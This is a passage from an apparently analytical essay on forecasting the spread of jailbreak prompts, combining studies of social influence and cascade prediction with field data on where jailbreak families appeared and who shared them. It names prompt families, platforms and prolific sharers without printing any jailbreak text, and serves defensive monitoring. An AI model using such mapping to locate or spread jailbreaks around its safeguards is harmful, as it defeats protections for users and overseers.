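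Seeing other people's choices also widened the gap between hits and flops. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, measure this gap with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get equal downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. In the first experiment it was 0.24 for the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second it was 0.19 for the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. Ranking the songs also made success about 50% less predictable, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Jailbreak Chat ranked prompts by votes, so it was closer to the second experiment.

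Salganik and Watts then ran a third experiment with an older, more international group of 2,930 people, and tested what helped forecast each song's share of downloads. They compared each forecast with the assumption that all songs would do equally well. For the second experiment, knowing the independent group's choices reduced the error by 16%, while knowing how the songs had done in a world from the third experiment reduced it by only 2%. Forecasts for the third experiment that used results from the second were 3% worse than assuming all songs would do equally well.

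The researchers call these comparisons "purely suggestive", and the worlds were more isolated from each other than online communities are. Someone who posts a jailbreak on a new forum can say that it worked elsewhere, so its reputation can carry over. But where the forum has its own vote counts and members judge the prompt afresh, its popularity elsewhere may be a poor guide to how popular it will become there.

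Jailbreaks also differ from songs in that they either get an answer or fail, whereas liking a song is a matter of taste. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If jailbreak users behave the same way, votes will affect which prompts they try, and the model's answers will affect which they keep. Chance would then matter most in determining which of several working jailbreaks gets noticed.

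### A ceiling on forecasts made before release

Music Lab showed that chance matters, but not how much it limits forecasts outside an experiment. Martin, Hofman and colleagues studied this question on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They divided the causes of a post's success into skill, which covers all the lasting traits of the post and its author that affect success, and luck, which is everything else. They measured forecasts by R², the proportion of the variation in cascade size that a forecast explains. If posts with identical skill still vary half as much as posts in general, no forecast based on skill can have an R² above 0.5.

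The researchers collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, using only information available before each tweet went out. Features of the content, including how well earlier tweets of the same link had done, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as follower count, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets the author's earlier tweets had received raised R² to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, for tweets with complete data on the author and content.

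More than half of the variation was still unexplained, which could be due to luck or to a missing feature that matters. Martin and colleagues think a missing feature is unlikely, because the author's past success predicted almost as well by itself as all the features together. To test this further, they simulated a network in which they knew everything that could affect a cascade except chance.

The network had seven million users, with a spread of connections similar to Twitter's. Each item passed from person to person with its own reproduction number, which is the average number of new people each sharer reaches. The researchers ran the same item from the same user 1,000 times to measure how much its results varied by chance. When all items had the same reproduction number, set to match real tweets, differences between the users who started the cascades explained nearly all the variation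 in results, and the highest possible R² was 0.93.

The ceiling on R² fell quickly when items had different reproduction numbers. It was 0.60 when those numbers averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 15% of the average, even for a forecaster who knew each item's exact number. The researchers think this is because a more varied set includes more items with high reproduction numbers, whose results are both larger and more variable. The last column of the table in the worked example shows the same effect. Errors in the forecaster's estimates also lowered the ceiling. In a simulation where every item had a reproduction number of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%.

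These figures depend on a simplified model of sharing, and the researchers acknowledge that R² is sensitive to extreme cases. A forecaster who misjudges the size of a few enormous cascades will get a low R² even if they ranked those cascades at the top. A monitor who only needs to decide which jailbreaks to look at first may therefore do better than the ceiling suggests. But Martin's team had far more data on users and their past posts than anyone is likely to have on people who share jailbreaks.

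### Copies of the same photo

Two years earlier, Cheng and colleagues had responded to Music Lab by comparing how far copies of the same photo spread on Facebook. Different people often upload the same photo, and each upload starts a separate cascade. The researchers used image-matching software to find 983 photos with many copies, which had started 38,073 cascades in total. Cascade sizes were very unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.787. Typically, one or a few copies of a photo spread widely and the rest hardly spread at all.

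For each photo, they picked ten cascades at random and used the early reshares to predict which would grow largest. They were right 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Timing features were again the most useful, and the copy that spread fastest at first tended to grow largest.

The paper adds that the largest cascade was among the top two picks "almost all the time", but its figures do not support this. It reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.662, an average that scores each photo 1 if the largest cascade was the first pick, 1/2 if it was the second, and so on. Since the first pick was right 49.7% of the time, the largest cascade was in the top two for at most 78% of photos.

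The copies were also less alike than the Music Lab worlds. The people who posted them had different audiences, and many people who saw one copy were friends with people who saw another. When a photo had at least ten copies, its largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of uploads as from the last fifth. Some of the variation that looks like luck therefore came from who posted the photo and when.

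### Forecasting before release and after early growth

The two results are compatible because the forecasters had different information. Martin and colleagues used only what was known before a tweet went out, while Cheng and colleagues waited for the first reshares. Martin's team calls waiting for early reshares "peeking" and sums up its logic as "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today."

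Suppose the growth model is applied to many identical posts, each with a branching factor of 0.9 and the Poisson assumption from before. About 41% will never be reshared, and just under 2% will get more than 100 reshares. Because the posts are identical, nobody could tell in advance which ones will spread, and the best forecast for each is nine reshares. Now suppose that one of them has reached 50 shares and ten more direct reshares are on the way. Its expected final size is 150. The post is no better than the others, but a forecaster can now use the record of its early luck.

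Early luck can also cause later success. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings of songs, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A forecaster can therefore use an early lead without knowing whether the item earned it, as long as the lead keeps attracting people.

Martin and colleagues argue that most people who ask for predictions want them before release, because they hope to learn how to create a success. A monitor has a different aim and can usually watch a jailbreak's early spread before making a prediction. The exception is a jailbreak that an AI company receives privately, before anyone has posted it. The company then has no early growth to examine, and Martin's results suggest that it could predict little from the wording alone about how far the jailbreak would spread, though it can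 still test whether the jailbreak works.

Waiting improves the forecast for a jailbreak that is already public, but chance still affects how far it spreads. The post with 50 shares has an expected final size of 150, with a standard deviation of 100, so it could easily stop at 80 or pass 250.

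## Forecast accuracy when tests run forward in time and successes are rare

SEISMIC uses a hand-written formula with a few quantities to estimate. Most researchers now instead train neural networks on thousands of past cascades to learn how early sharing relates to later growth. Models from 2026 have lower errors than earlier ones, but often on tests that are easier than real forecasting. People who monitor jailbreaks need forecasts for next month's, nearly all of which will stay small.

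### How the models of 2026 work

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, tested a graph network on trees of posts and replies from Bluesky and three Reddit forums. Each post starts as a list of numbers that encodes its text, the time since the first post and the time since the post it answers. The network updates each list three times using the lists of neighbouring posts, so information travels up and down the tree. It then averages the lists and predicts six outcomes, including the number of posts, the number of participants and the likes on the first post.

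The observation windows ranged from 2 minutes on Bluesky to 180 minutes on the forum r/Futurology. The forecasts covered horizons of 4 to 24 hours, as well as each discussion's final state. Errors generally grew with the horizon. As in the Facebook study, timing was important, and leaving it out raised the error for the number of participants by 21%. Text mattered most for predicting likes. Large language models given the same discussions did worse than the graph network, even after further training on past discussions.

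A neural differential equation treats time as continuous. The model summarises a cascade in a list of numbers, H, and a neural network f determines how H changes between shares:

dH/dt = f(H).

When someone shares the item, a second network moves H to a new value that depends on who shared it. A long silence therefore changes the forecast, as in a self-exciting model, but the researchers don't have to choose the shape of the decay. In *Modeling Trend Dynamics with Variational Neural ODEs for Information Popularity Prediction*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) run this process forwards and backwards over the early shares. Their model, VNOIP, then uses another differential equation to predict the growth curve up to the forecast horizon.

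Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network with Adaptive Clustering Learning Mechanism for Information Popularity Prediction*, restrict the growth curve more tightly. They penalise their network during training when its forecast deviates from an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Such a curve fits the average growth of cascades with an R² of 0.99, but an average over thousands of cascades is much smoother than any single cascade.

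A tabular foundation model is a network trained on a huge number of tables before it is applied to a new subject. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one called TabPFN, which was trained on millions of synthetic tables. Its input is a table with one row per cascade. The columns hold early measurements, such as the number of shares, the median gap between them and the sharers' average follower count, plus compressed information about text, images and the network of users. The rows for past cascades also contain the outcome, and TabPFN compares rows to estimate the outcome for a new cascade. The full system, TFM4POP, adds a neural differential equation for timing and a little extra training on cascades.

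This approach could suit jailbreaks, because a monitor will have few past cases to train on. When Zhu and colleagues replaced TabPFN with an ordinary network of similar size, the error rose by 15% on Twitter data and 71% on data from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. But even their smaller dataset had 7,205 cascades, far more than anyone has recorded for jailbreaks.

*CasHyper* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) also combines a graph network with a neural differential equation, but it predicts which user will share an item next, not how far the item will spread.

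### How large the errors are

Most of these studies report the mean squared logarithmic error, or MSLE, which is the average of

(log₂(actual + 1) − log₂(forecast + 1))².

The mean squared logarithmic error (MSLE) compares the forecast and actual numbers of shares, counting only those after the observation window. It uses base-2 logarithms, so a forecast of twice or half the actual number has a squared error of about 1. The square root of the MSLE is therefore a typical error measured in doublings. An MSLE of 4 means a typical error of two doublings, or a factor of four.

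| Model and data | Observation window | Horizon | MSLE | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNOIP, Twitter hashtags | 1 day | 15 days | 4.03 | 4.0 |
| VNOIP, Twitter hashtags | 2 days | 15 days | 3.06 | 3.4 |
| VNOIP, Weibo posts | 30 minutes | 24 hours | 2.14 | 2.8 |
| VNOIP, Weibo posts | 1 hour | 24 hours | 2.04 | 2.7 |
| VNOIP, citations of physics papers | 3 years | 20 years | 1.25 | 2.2 |
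| VNOIP, citations of physics papers | 5 years | 20 years | 1.16 | 2.1 |
| TFM4POP, Twitter posts | 1 hour | 3 days | 1.24 | 2.2 |
| TFM4POP, Twitter posts | 3 hours | 3 days | 1.29 | 2.2 |
| TFM4POP, Weibo posts on news events | 30 minutes | 24 hours | 2.75 | 3.2 |
| TFM4POP, Weibo posts on news events | 1 hour | 24 hours | 2.23 | 2.8 |

With a typical error of a factor of 2.8, a forecast of 100 further shares is compatible with an actual count of about 36 to 280. Simpler methods are sometimes nearly as accurate. On the Twitter posts, a small neural network using only hand-made features had an MSLE of 1.45 after one hour, which is a typical error of a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.2 for TFM4POP. On the Weibo news posts, the gap after 30 minutes was wider, at 3.9 compared with 3.2.

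Errors from different papers are not comparable, even for the same model. The VNOIP paper reports an MSLE of 3.69 for CasFlow, a 2021 model, on Twitter hashtags after two days of observation. Jin and colleagues report 1.66 with the same observation window and a longer horizon. How researchers choose and prepare cascades can evidently affect the error more than the choice of model.

Some of those choices give the forecaster knowledge that a monitor would not have. Zhu and colleagues built their Weibo dataset from posts that had more than five reposts when they gathered the data, and Sahu and colleagues left out discussions that had already ended within the observation window. A monitor watching a post after 30 minutes cannot know that it will pass five reposts, or that its last reply has already arrived. A monitor could apply the VNOIP team's rule, however, because it depends on a count that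 is visible when the forecast is due. The team kept only cascades with at least ten early participants, which left 10,440 of 86,764 hashtags for the one-day window.

### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers test a model on cascades that they kept out of its training. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, a study that they first posted in October 2025, compare three ways of separating the two:

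- **Random Cascade.** The researchers assign cascades to the training and test sets at random, whatever their dates. Each cascade runs on its own clock, so the model might use the first hour of every cascade to forecast the rest of its first day.
- **Full Temporal.** The researchers divide the calendar into four consecutive windows. In training, the model uses activity in the first window to forecast the number of shares in the second. In the test, it uses the third window to forecast the fourth. The pair in between, from the second window to the third, serves for tuning. Every cascade with activity in the observed window counts, however old it is.
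- **Inductive User.** The windows are the same, but nobody who appears in the training set may appear in the test set.

Splitting prompts randomly into training and test sets can cause temporal leakage, in which information from the test period reaches the model in training. Suppose a news story sends thousands of new readers to a jailbreak forum in the second week of June, and every prompt posted that week spreads further than usual. A random split puts some of those prompts in each set. The model can learn from the training prompts which users were active that week and that their posts did well. Its forecasts for the test prompts will then look impressive, although they use information that nobody had when the prompts appeared.

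Peng and colleagues report that most earlier studies used random splits, and they list the VNOIP paper among those that do not separate training and test data by time. Jin's team describes a 70/15/15 split between training, tuning and testing, and Sahu's team describes an 80/10/10 split, both without a time boundary. Zhu and colleagues use "leakage-free" training to mean only that a cascade's own outcome never appears in the table the model uses to predict it.

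Language models can also leak later information into a forecast. Zhu's team used Qwen3-Max, a commercial language model, to assess how far each Weibo post might spread. They restricted it to information available at the time, but its training data may have covered the same news events. Any effect on their results was probably small, since replacing its assessments with the posts' raw text raised the MSLE only from 2.66 to 2.72.

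Peng's team first demonstrated the problem with 1,000 artificial cascades. The test cascades grew like the training cascades in one scenario, which should make forecasting easier, and differently in the other. Under a random split, all eight models had much larger errors on the similar cascades (5.1 to 6.4) than on the different ones (0.5 to 0.9). A forward-in-time split removed this reversal, but only four of the eight models then did better on the similar cascades. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of split affects the result than that the forward-in-time split is right.

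### What happened when the tests ran forward

Peng and colleagues then ran seven models on four real datasets. The first contains Twitter hashtags from spring 2012, which Weng's team had collected. The second contains Weibo posts from a single day in 2016, and the third, APS, contains citations of papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The fourth, Taoke, is new. It covers 2,862 products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao over four days in August 2025, and records promoters passing on offers and customers buying the goods.

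The table gives the MSLE on APS under the random split, then the errors on all four datasets under Full Temporal. The forward windows lasted five years for APS, two days for Twitter, one hour for Weibo and one day for Taoke.

| Model | APS, random | APS, forward | Twitter, forward | Weibo, forward | Taoke, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasTemp | 1.07 | 1.92 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 0.80 |
| VNOIP | 1.74 | 2.40 | 1.22 | 2.48 | 6.57 |
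| CasCN | 1.19 | 2.50 | 1.19 | 2.59 | 3.43 |
| DeepHawkes | 1.43 | 2.52 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 3.36 |
| CasFlow | 1.06 | 2.66 | 1.24 | 1.63 | 2.29 |
| CTCP | 1.36 | 2.80 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 8.38 |
| CasDo | 2.08 | 4.84 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 27.17 |

On APS, every model had a larger error when the test ran forward in time than under a random split. The increase ranged from 37.9% for VNOIP, which rose from sixth place to second, to 151.3% for CasFlow, which fell from first to fifth. CasTemp, a lightweight model that Peng's team built as a baseline, took first place. But CasTemp and CasFlow had been almost level under the random split, and CasTemp came first on the other three datasets under all three splits. Peng's team used the published settings for the other models, which may have given CasTemp some advantage.

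On Taoke, 79.9% of users overlapped between the training and test sets under the random split, and 63.3% under Full Temporal. A model could therefore do well by remembering which promoters sell a lot. On the other three datasets, the overlap was lower under the random split than under Full Temporal. On APS it was 7.2% compared with 17.5%, so user overlap cannot explain why APS looked so easy under the random split.

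The other three datasets, Twitter, Weibo and Taoke, show no general inflation either. The forward test produced a lower error than the random one in 14 of their 21 comparisons, including six of the seven on Twitter. This may be partly because Full Temporal also changes the task. The model has to predict how much activity the next calendar window will bring, and some of the cascades are already well established by then. A monitor therefore cannot correct a published error by adding a standard penalty for leakage, and someone has to rerun the model with the dates in order.

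Even Full Temporal may be too lenient a test for jailbreak forecasts. Peng and colleagues report a 100% overlap between training and test items, because the same hashtag or product can stay active from one window to the next. They allow this because a shop would want forecasts for products it already sells. Someone monitoring jailbreaks mostly needs forecasts for techniques that have just appeared, so their test set should contain only those.

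The monitor must also train only on outcomes that were known by the end of training. If the horizon is 28 days and training ends on 30 June, it can use only the results of jailbreaks posted by 2 June. Including later ones would give it information from July.

Changes over time make an old model less reliable even without leakage. Only about 10% of the users active in either of two neighbouring Weibo windows were active in both. On Taoke, most users and products carried over, but the average cascade grew from 51.8 shares in the first window to 71.8 in the fourth. A model that had learned typical cascade sizes from the first window would tend to underestimate later ones.

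The Taoke purchases are roughly comparable to people using a jailbreak after seeing it. CasTemp's error was 1.96 for purchases and 0.80 for promotions. Its purchase forecast was within 40% of the true number in 54.6% of cases, compared with 18.4% for the next best model. Replacing its forecast of promotions with the true future number barely improved the purchase forecasts, so most of the remaining error came from forecasting purchases from promotions. If the same is true of jailbreaks, even a perfect forecast of sharing would leave much uncertainty about use.

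### Why most alerts are wrong when successes are rare

A model can pass a forward-in-time test and still raise mostly false alarms. The outcome depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the proportion of all items that go on to spread widely. The sensitivity, s, is the proportion of those items that the forecaster flags. The false positive rate, f, is the proportion of the other items that it flags anyway. Precision, the proportion of flagged items that do spread widely, is then

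precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

The forecaster in the earlier example, which was wrong about one cascade in five, has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. If 1% of 1,000 new techniques spread widely, 8 of its 206 alerts are correct, a precision of 3.9%. Its precision is much higher when successes are more common.

| Base rate | Where it applies | Alerts per 1,000 items | Correct alerts | Precision |
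|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doubling test on Facebook | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 25% | Top quarter by likes, as in the test by Sahu and colleagues | 350 | 200 | 57% |
| 8.4% | A figure from field data on jailbreaks | 250 | 67 | 27% |
| 1% | The example above | 206 | 8 | 3.9% |

An alert from this forecaster always multiplies the odds by s/f, which is 4. At a base rate of 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1. At 1%, they go from 1:99 to 4:99, so the item still has only about a 4% chance of spreading. For half of its alerts to be correct at that base rate, the forecaster would have to cut its false positive rate from 20% to 0.8% while keeping the same sensitivity.

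Savatteri and colleagues point out that engagement is continuous, so an item counts as "viral" only once someone sets a threshold. The base rate therefore depends partly on where that threshold is set. A lower threshold could improve a monitor's precision, but many of the correct alerts would then be for jailbreaks that never spread far enough to matter.

### Scores that hide the false alarms

The forecaster in the example is right 80% of the time in a test with equal numbers of successes and failures. At a base rate of 1%, its accuracy is still 80% because it correctly classifies 792 of the 990 failures, but its precision falls from 80% to 3.9%.

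AUC does not account for how rare successes are either, because it measures only how often a model scores a random success above a random failure. Sahu's graph network had an AUC of 0.81 for picking out Bluesky posts that would finish in the top quarter by likes. With the same AUC for the top 1%, it would raise far more false alarms for each success it found.

The MSLE can even be lower for a forecaster that misses every success than for one that predicts them all. Suppose 990 techniques each get 3 more copies and ten each get 511. A forecaster that predicts 3 for everything makes no error on the 990. On each of the ten it is wrong by seven doublings, which adds 49 to the sum of squared errors. Its MSLE is 490/1,000, or 0.49, lower than any error in the tables above. A second forecaster predicts the ten successes perfectly but expects 7 copies instead of 3 for all the others. Its MSLE is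 0.99, about twice as high, although only this forecaster could help a monitor.

Resampling also makes published scores harder to apply to real monitoring. In the Bluesky data used by Sahu and colleagues, about 87% of discussions were small, with 3 to 10 posts. To keep these from dominating, they sampled each size group in proportion to the square root of its frequency. If there were only two groups, small and larger, this would change an 87:13 mix to about 72:28. That helps a model learn about large discussions, but the test then contains a larger share of them than a monitor would encounter.

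### What to measure instead

A monitor with time to examine 20 techniques a week should ask what share of the 20 highest-ranked ones went on to spread. This share, the precision among the top alerts, measures the part of the ranking that the monitor will use. If only ten techniques spread in the period, even a perfect ranking would have a precision of 50%, so the monitor should also ask how many of those ten were in the top 20.

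Measuring forecast accuracy requires a long test period when successes are rare. A forecaster that catches eight of ten successes has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. A forward-in-time test on one month of jailbreaks might not include enough successes to distinguish a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

A forecaster also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the items it gives a 30% chance of spreading do spread. *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) tested calibration on Reddit posts, 9.7% of which counted as viral. The forecasts were reasonably calibrated up to a probability of about 0.5, and most were below 0.4. A monitor that acted only on probabilities above 0.5 would therefore act on few posts, and would rely on forecasts whose calibration was less certain.

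Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of successes and failures gives a new jailbreak an 80% chance of spreading. If only 1% of jailbreaks spread, and nothing else differs from the training data, the correct figure is 3.9%, by the same calculation as before. The ranking of jailbreaks would not change, but anyone who took the 80% literally would expect about 20 times too many successes.

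Lead time is the time between an alert and the point at which the jailbreak has spread widely. Suppose wide spread means reaching three online communities. If a jailbreak reaches its third community on its second day and the alert comes a day later, the forecast is correct but too late. An average error at a fixed horizon does not show this, so researchers should report the median lead time of correct alerts and the number of jailbreaks that spread widely before any alert.

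In discussions on r/Futurology, waiting longer made forecasts more accurate, but by then people had written more of the posts. The graph network of Sahu and colleagues identified the top quarter of posts by likes with an AUC of 0.80 after 30 minutes, 0.87 after 90 and 0.91 after 180. At those times, people had already written 2.9%, 7.9% and 16.3% of all eventual posts.

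## Field data on how jailbreaks and other AI misuse spread

The 8.4% base rate in the last section comes from data gathered by Shen and colleagues, which are still the fullest record of where jailbreaks appeared and who posted them. From December 2022 to December 2023, they collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, including 1,405 that users there had presented as jailbreaks.

| Platform | Sources | Jailbreak prompts | Share of all jailbreak prompts | Accounts sharing jailbreaks |
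|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 forums | 425 | 30% | 351 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 469 | 33% | 210 |
| Prompt websites | 3 | 509 | 36% | 277, without Jailbreak Chat |
| Published datasets | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | unknown |

These figures probably understate how often people copied jailbreaks. On Reddit and Discord, the researchers looked for prompts in the standard layouts that members use for sharing, such as a table, so they would usually have missed prompts pasted into replies. They found only 176 jailbreak prompts in the 163,549 posts they gathered from r/ChatGPT, the largest of the three forums.

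### Who shares jailbreaks

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (78.7%) did so only once. Those accounts had no earlier jailbreaks whose spread a forecaster could check.

Shen and colleagues found a small, much more active group of 28 accounts that worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. Together they posted about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. The most prolific, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its jailbreaks to newer models. A monitor could watch such accounts closely, but would need months to identify them.

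At most 35 of the 803 accounts shared jailbreaks in more than one source, since the account counts for the individual sources add up to 838. The number of people who did so may be higher, because people can use different names on different sites. When a jailbreak moved between sites, different accounts usually posted it in each place, so a monitor who only followed known accounts would miss most of these moves.

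### Large and small prompt families

Most of the 131 prompt families stayed small. Shen and colleagues compared those with fewer than nine prompts to the larger ones.

| Average per family | Small families | Large families |
|---|---|---|
| Sources reached | 2 | 7 |
| Accounts sharing it | 2 | 24 |
| Days over which people shared it | 42 | 208 |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of large families. It classifies 90.84% of families as small, which is 119 and leaves 12 large ones, but it describes only 11. The table's averages probably cover all 12, because the 11 listed families lasted 211 days on average and the table gives 208. The calculations below use 11, and the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

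Some of the contrast between large and small families follows from the definition. Each prompt belongs to one source, so a family of two prompts cannot reach more than two sources. The researchers also sorted the families by their size at the end of the year, so the averages describe how large families turned out but don't show whether they already looked different in their first week.

Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference. People share jailbreaks that work and write variants of them, while those that attract little interest soon disappear. Users did care about effectiveness, since comments on jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked.

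Large families did not always spread widely. Two of the 11, "Exception" and "Narrative", appeared only on the prompt website FlowGPT, even though dozens of accounts shared them. If success means having at least nine prompts and reaching more than one source, only nine families succeeded, and the base rate falls to 6.9%.

The most widely spread family, which the researchers call "Basic", also seems to have started slowly. Its first prompt appeared on the forum r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants didn't reach other forums or Discord channels until 9 February. A forecaster who tracked the family for its first 28 days would have seen it only on that forum. However, the earliest prompts in the data from the other two Reddit forums date from February, so the researchers may have missed earlier copies there.

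Jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites 23 days later on average, but this pattern changed during the year. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the prompts, and more families began to appear there. A forecaster trained on data from the first half of the year would have treated a website listing as a late sign of success, even though jailbreaks increasingly started on websites. Members also deliberately kept some prompts, such as the "Anarchy" family, on Discord, so those didn't follow the usual route either.

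### What 11 successes can show

Suppose that someone tests a forecaster on these families and it flags 9 of the 11 large ones. Its estimated sensitivity is 82%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true values that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed sensitivity (9/11), n is the number of jailbreaks that spread (11), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.74 ± 0.21, so the forecaster's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 95% of the jailbreaks that spread.

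The 120 small families provide a better estimate of the false positive rate. If the forecaster wrongly flags 24 of them, its false positive rate is 20%, with an interval from 14% to 28%. It would then have raised 33 alerts in total, of which nine (27%) are correct, and the interval for this precision runs from 15% to 44%. A monitor deciding how many people to assign to alerts would not know whether to expect one in seven to be correct or nearly one in two.

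A precise estimate would require far more data. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points either way, a test needs roughly

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 successes.

At a base rate of 8.4%, that means about 2,900 prompt families, 22 times as many as Shen and colleagues found in a year.

A forward-in-time test would have even fewer successes. Nine of the 11 large families first appeared between 8 January and 3 April 2023. If a forecaster trained on everything up to the end of April, only two large families would remain for the test, both of which never left FlowGPT. Families that appeared late in the year also had less time to reach nine prompts before the data ended, so some that count as failures might have become large by the following spring.

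### Vote histories from Jailbreak Chat

Piet and colleagues recovered vote counts over time for 76 jailbreaks on Jailbreak Chat, the closest data there are to growth curves for individual jailbreaks. The counts come from 188 archived copies of the site made between 26 February and 27 December 2023. That averages one copy every 1.6 days, but some days have several and others none, so the researchers filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between neighbouring counts.

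They used these counts to simulate about 3,000 choices of jailbreak, at ten a day. Novices, who follow total votes, made half of the choices, and experienced users, who follow rising votes, made the rest.

Suppose the site lists two jailbreaks. The first has 200 net votes and gains one a day, while the second has 40 and gains four a day. A novice has a 200/240, or 83%, chance of picking the first. An experienced user has a 4/5, or 80%, chance of picking the second. Across both kinds of user, the two jailbreaks are almost equally popular, with 52% of choices going to the first.

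Anyone who tested a forecast against these simulated choices would only find out how well it predicted votes, because the votes determine the choices.

The finished *JailbreaksOverTime* dataset cannot be used to test early forecasts of votes either, because it omits the rise in votes before each jailbreak's peak. With the archived copies, a researcher could try to predict from each jailbreak's first week of votes whether it would end up in the top tenth. That would give only seven or eight positive cases, fewer than in the data from Shen's team. Jailbreaks already on the site on 26 February would have no record of their first votes. According to Shen and colleagues, the site stopped updating after May 2023, so most of the 76 probably arrived within a few months of each other. Such a test could show whether early votes help predict the outcome at all, but it could not measure accuracy precisely.

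### A monitoring system that has not yet measured spread

The *PrompTrend* study by Gasmi and colleagues is more recent and covers more kinds of sources. Its software checked Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums every hour, using keywords and a language model to pick out possible jailbreaks. It found 352 candidates between January and May 2025, of which the researchers could process 312. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts: 85 (43%) from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from security forums.

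Removing duplicates makes sense for testing prompts on models, but a study of spread needs to count near-copies of the same prompt. The design calls for recording where each copy came from, which would let the system follow a prompt between platforms, but the study reports no such histories. Its example of a jailbreak moving from a forum to GitHub, then to Discord and X, and then to Reddit is hypothetical.

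The researchers conclude that jailbreaks take shape on Discord before they move to slower platforms, but a single snapshot cannot establish this because it contains no later observations of the same prompts. The 43% also depends on which sites the software searched, and it did not search prompt websites such as FlowGPT. Of the prompts found on Discord and Reddit alone, Discord supplied 58% in this study and a similar 52% in the 2023 data from Shen's team.

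The planned risk score gives propagation velocity a weight of 15%, but the score that Gasmi and colleagues computed leaves it out. Of that score's three equally weighted parts, community adoption comes closest to measuring spread. It reflects the engagement a prompt had already received when the software collected it, so it does not measure later growth.

The study's headline accuracy of 78% measures how well the framework separated low-risk prompts from moderate-risk ones, so it doesn't concern spread either. In tests on commercial models, moderate-risk prompts worked 16.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for low-risk ones. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers moved the boundaries between risk levels after finding that prompts scoring 42 to 47 had worked less often than those scoring 34 to 41.

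A second round of data collection would make the system much more useful for forecasting. The researchers could record each prompt's adoption score one month, count its copies the next, and check whether the scores predicted the counts.

### Evidence from real conversations

Records of chatbot conversations come closer to showing what people do than forum posts, which show what they share. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections totaling 2.2 million conversations. Some came from general users and others from people more likely to test a model's limits, such as participants at the hacker conference DEF CON.

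The researchers used software to score the toxicity of each message on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. By this definition, 36,288 conversations (1.6%) were successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) were failed ones.

This definition includes much that is not jailbreaking in the usual sense. It counts a user who insults a chatbot and gets a rude reply as a successful jailbreaker, but may miss one who politely obtains dangerous instructions. Piet and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary conversations from WildChat, the second largest of the six collections. They generated new answers to the prompts with another model and examined the 1,200 prompts that drew toxic answers, of which only 54 (4.5%) were jailbreaks. The totals that Creo and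 colleagues report are therefore better evidence about toxic conversations than about how many people used jailbreaks.

Their results over time come from WildChat alone, because the other collections have no dates or cover only short periods. The toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly stable from month to month, but the toxicity of the models' answers fell in June 2023 and remained lower. The drop was small but clear, with a Cliff's delta of −0.217 (the probability that a random value from one group is higher than one from another, minus the probability that it is lower). The researchers attribute it to updates of OpenAI's models.

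Overall toxicity could stay stable even as individual jailbreaks rise and fall in use. For example, the total would not change if a thousand people switched from one prompt family to another. Researchers could check for such shifts by searching dated conversations for the wording of the families that Shen's team identified, then counting how many people used each one per week. This would also show whether a family becomes popular on forums before or after people start using it.

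*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* draws on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It reports substantial interest in generative AI but little evidence that AI has lowered the skill needed for cybercrime. It argues that the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors is overstated, partly because newcomers learn from other people and value the social contact. People who did adopt AI mostly used mainstream products. A forecaster who relied on forum discussion would probably overestimate how much criminals use AI.

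### When requests and results are public

The same study distinguishes misuse that takes specialist effort from misuse that a product allows without adaptation. Its example of the second kind is the wave of sexualised images that people made with Grok in the winter of 2025–26. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users can mention the account under someone else's post, and its answer appears in the same thread.

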